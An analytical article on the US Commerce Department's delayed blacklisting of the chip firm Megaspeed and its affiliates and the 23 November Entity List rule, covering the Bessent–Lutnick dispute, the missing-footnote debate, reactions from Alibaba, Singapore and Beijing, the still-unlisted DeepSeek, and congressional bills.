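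Other outlets' reporting supports some of this account. *US Treasury Secy Confronts Commerce Secy* (2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter described the confrontation to CNN. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports*, the Washington Post also reported that Trump had directed Lutnick three times to pursue more restrictions, and that Lutnick had objected that they would spark a trade war. But only a few people were in the room, so these outlets may have shared some sources.

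Commerce's spokesperson, Kristen Eichamer, denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick. She did not immediately comment on the other allegations, which matter more.

Most of Axios's sources were plainly on Bessent's side, and one called Lutnick's answer in the Situation Room "bullshit". They had good reason to make Lutnick look evasive. But if they had only wanted to hurt him, they could have said he was protecting Nvidia, which would have been much more damaging that week than saying he feared a trade war. This makes the motive they did report more believable.

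#### Trump's defence of Lutnick

Trump spoke about the dispute on 16 November as he left for Asia, where he was due to meet Xi Jinping. "If you did do something, you could have a blow-up with China," he told reporters. He added that relations were very good, that he understood both sides and that he would make a decision. He also defended Lutnick, saying he was simply being careful not to upset China, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*.

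These remarks are not fully consistent with the Axios account, in which Trump had made his decision eleven days earlier. His advisers may have exaggerated how firm he had been. He may also have changed his mind, since one official told Axios that Lutnick had previously met Trump alone to talk him out of the restrictions. In that case Trump shares responsibility for the delay, and Lutnick was exploiting the president's hesitation rather than defying a settled order. Trump did not overrule or replace Lutnick, though he could have done so at any time.

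### How far this confirms the report on DeepSeek

The June story's account of the motive now looks much stronger. Reuters' sources said Kessler was avoiding Chinese listings for fear of escalating tensions. Five months later, the president gave, on the record, essentially the same reason for his commerce secretary's caution about Megaspeed.

Trump had a reason to prefer this explanation, because caution toward Beijing sounds more statesmanlike than neglect or a favour to Nvidia. But Reuters had reported the diplomatic motive in June, before Megaspeed became a scandal that anyone needed to explain away.

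The dispute also makes it more likely that the resistance came from Commerce rather than a White House order. Reuters named Kessler, and the Axios sources described both him and Lutnick as central to the dispute. White House officials were among those pressing Commerce to act on Megaspeed, although several outlets had blamed the White House for the hold on DeepSeek. According to Curi and Caputo, those officials had been pressing Commerce since the autumn of 2025, which is also when Kessler reportedly began avoiding Chinese listings.

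None of this confirms that the committee approved listing DeepSeek. Bessent, Trump and the Axios sources discussed Megaspeed and suspected chip smugglers but did not mention DeepSeek. Shepardson's article on the criticism of Lutnick mentioned the June story as background but gave no new evidence for it. No one knows whether Trump would approve listing DeepSeek, either. In May and August he was backing a crackdown on diverted chips, which is a different decision from restricting China's best-known AI developer by name.

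If Lutnick expected a trade war over Megaspeed, a Singapore company, he would have had more reason to expect one over DeepSeek. This inference fails if Commerce was instead shielding Nvidia, because DeepSeek matters little to Nvidia's business.

### The rule of 23 November

BIS filed the rule on a Monday, for publication in the Federal Register that Wednesday. It lists these companies:

| Country in the rule | Companies |
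|---|---|
| Singapore | Megaspeed International Pte. Ltd., Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore) Private Limited, Swiftdata Pte. Ltd. |
| Malaysia | MSFusion Sdn. Bhd., Speedmatrix Sdn. Bhd., PT Megaspeed International |
| Thailand | Megaspeed (Thailand) Co., Ltd. |

Apex belongs to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The other six are Megaspeed and companies affiliated with it, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Because the affiliates rule was suspended, BIS had to name each company.

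The terms are the usual strict ones: a licence requirement for everything subject to the EAR and a presumption of denial.

BIS cited only the risk of diversion for all seven listings. It didn't describe the evidence against any individual company, name Alibaba as Apex's owner or explain Apex's connection to Megaspeed. As with Zhipu, BIS evidently didn't need to publish a detailed case, even against a company owned by one of China's largest technology groups.

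The speed of the listing also counts against the theory that BIS was too weak to act. BIS filed the rule 18 days after the Oval Office meeting and 10 days after Bessent's interview, though officials may have drafted the entries months earlier.

The choice of companies is still consistent with a wish to avoid listing companies in China. Commerce satisfied its critics in Washington without adding any company in China, and Apex was the only one of the seven with a large Chinese owner. BIS wrote that the End-User Review Committee had decided on the additions but did not give the date of the vote, so it is unclear whether any of these listings had been pending alongside DeepSeek's or whether the committee took them up only in November.

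### The missing footnote

The wording disappointed some people who had wanted Megaspeed listed. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, pointed out that BIS had left out a footnote it often attaches to stop a company from buying AI chips. He questioned whether the entries could block those purchases without it.

The objection depends on where the chips come from. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of them. A chip shipped from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Singapore may never enter the United States, though American law can still apply to it under the foreign direct product rule.

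McGuire worried about the absence of the version of the foreign direct product rule that BIS applies to particular companies by footnote. BIS relies on the version for advanced AI chips, which needs no footnote.

BIS rejected McGuire's reading. Its spokesperson, Thomas Wackman, said exporting advanced chips to Megaspeed was now unlawful even if they were made outside the United States. Another Commerce official said existing regulations already put all AI chips shipped abroad under the bureau's jurisdiction.

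BIS is probably right about AI chips. Its data-centre rule from the week before requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and would be nearly useless if it did not cover chips made in Taiwan. A supplier that relied on McGuire's argument to ship to Megaspeed would also take a large risk, since BIS could prosecute it or add it to the Entity List.

McGuire's objection is stronger for other equipment. The official's answer covers only advanced computing items, but a data centre also needs ordinary storage, cooling and network hardware. Megaspeed may still be able to buy these from companies in South Korea or Taiwan that make them without much American content. That would help a company that already has AI chips and wants to keep them running, though it would matter little to one that can no longer get them. The same would be true of DeepSeek if BIS listed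 it on these terms.

Adding the footnote would have removed the doubt, and BIS has not explained why it left it out.

### Reactions

#### Alibaba

*Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (Liang, 2026) reports that Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous", denied that Apex had ever diverted restricted chips and promised to "seek all legal avenues". It also reports that Apex's registered address is in a Singapore building that Alibaba leases with its online shopping unit Lazada. Alibaba does not dispute that it owns Apex.

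Apex has few legal options. The committee would have to agree unanimously to remove it. A lawsuit would also be difficult, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the law that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. Apex could still bring a constitutional claim.

The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions* (2026) presented the listing as a blow to Alibaba's AI plans. The size of the blow depends on what Apex was buying, which BIS did not disclose. The restrictions apply only to Apex. Alibaba itself is still not on the Entity List, and Commerce had already licensed sales of 75,000 advanced chips to it. As a result, BIS presumes that it should refuse chip sales to Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore but considers sales to the parent company in China case by case.

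#### Singapore

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, did not object to the listing. In Canberra on 24 November, he said that investigations into Megaspeed were continuing and that his government was talking to American authorities. According to CNBC, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, he did not want companies to use Singapore as a "conduit" for getting around American export controls. Singaporean officials had joined the inspection of Megaspeed in June 2025, so the listing can't have surprised them much.

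#### Beijing

Beijing was angrier about the data-centre rule than about the Megaspeed listing. On 17 November a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called the data-centre rule a typical example of economic coercion, said it departed from what the two countries had agreed, and promised "necessary measures". He made this threat six days before BIS filed the rule listing Megaspeed, though some later coverage could leave the impression that he was responding to the listing.

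No Chinese retaliation for the listing had become public by early December. On 24 November, the day after the filing, China extended its suspension of part of its controls on dual-use exports to the United States. Chinese officials had probably decided on the extension in advance, but they could have withheld it to punish Washington quickly.

The trade war that Lutnick reportedly predicted has not started. But China may still respond, since it waited two weeks before retaliating for the Pentagon's list in June. Officials also can infer little from its restraint over companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand about how it would respond to a listing of DeepSeek or CXMT.

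### The companies still waiting

DeepSeek was still not on the Entity List in early December, and there were no reports that BIS had added CXMT or other companies from the backlog since the Megaspeed rule. BIS had shown that it could add names again, so the pause no longer explained why these companies were unlisted. Officials might have been preparing a larger round, since 100 entries take longer to check than seven. They might also have treated Megaspeed as an exception that the scandal forced on them.

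The timing gives some support to the second possibility. Trump and Lutnick were due in China for the Asia-Pacific summit in the week before BIS filed the rule, and Commerce kept Megaspeed off the list until that week had passed, despite already intense pressure to add it. But the administration announced the data-centre rule on the day Trump left for Asia. The Treasury and the National Security Council, which had written that rule, were apparently less worried than Commerce about spoiling the trip.

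### Pressure from Congress

Lawmakers from both parties blamed Lutnick. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that oversees Commerce, made the most detailed complaint in a letter of 16 November, which the committee's Democrats published as *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). She accused the department of resisting months of warnings about Megaspeed from Treasury, State and Defense, and of suspending its investigation after hearing from Nvidia's general counsel. She wrote that the suspension had let Megaspeed keep acquiring advanced chips.

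That last charge is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, unless Megaspeed bought through other sellers. If it did, Nvidia's private "no sell" list was a poor substitute for an Entity List entry, which binds every supplier.

Cantwell also complained in her letter that Commerce had refused to restrict Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries. The department announced the data-centre rule the same day, which made that complaint out of date.

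Elizabeth Warren, another Democratic senator, demanded that Lutnick and Kessler explain why they had not closed loopholes in the controls. Among Republicans, John Kennedy wanted answers about approved chip sales to China, Tom Cotton pressed Lutnick to act against CXMT, and Jim Banks told Fox News that Lutnick had not used his power to list Megaspeed. Raw Story reported that Lutnick had agreed to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December. Senators could use that hearing to ask him whether the End-User Review Committee approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, a question no official has yet had to answer in public.

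#### Ricketts's 30-day deadline

In the week before the listing, Republican senator Pete Ricketts proposed a bill that would have made Commerce decide within 30 days whether to blacklist Megaspeed, with restrictions in the meantime. BIS has since blacklisted the company, as he wanted. The bill applied only to Megaspeed, so it would not have affected DeepSeek.

A general version that gave BIS a deadline for publishing what the End-User Review Committee approves would stop Commerce from leaving an approved name unpublished indefinitely. Commerce could still argue against a listing or appeal to the president. The interim restrictions would also remove much of the benefit of stalling.

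#### The three bills in the defence package

As of 24 November, three broader bills with support from both parties were on course to become part of the annual defence bill, which Congress could pass within weeks. OpenAI and other leading AI developers backed them. As their sponsors introduced them:

- The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced AI chips to China, much as it can with arms sales.
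- The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying where they are, which would make smuggling easier to detect.
- The MATCH Act would press allied countries to match American restrictions on selling chipmaking equipment to China.

Congress may still change these provisions or drop them before the final vote. The bills cover chips and chipmaking machines, so they would not put DeepSeek on the Entity List or force BIS to publish its entry. But they could have some of the same effects. Under the AI Overwatch Act, Congress could block a sale of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek even if Commerce had approved it. The MATCH Act could make it harder for CXMT to get Japanese and Dutch machines, whose sale an ordinary Entity List entry might not stop.
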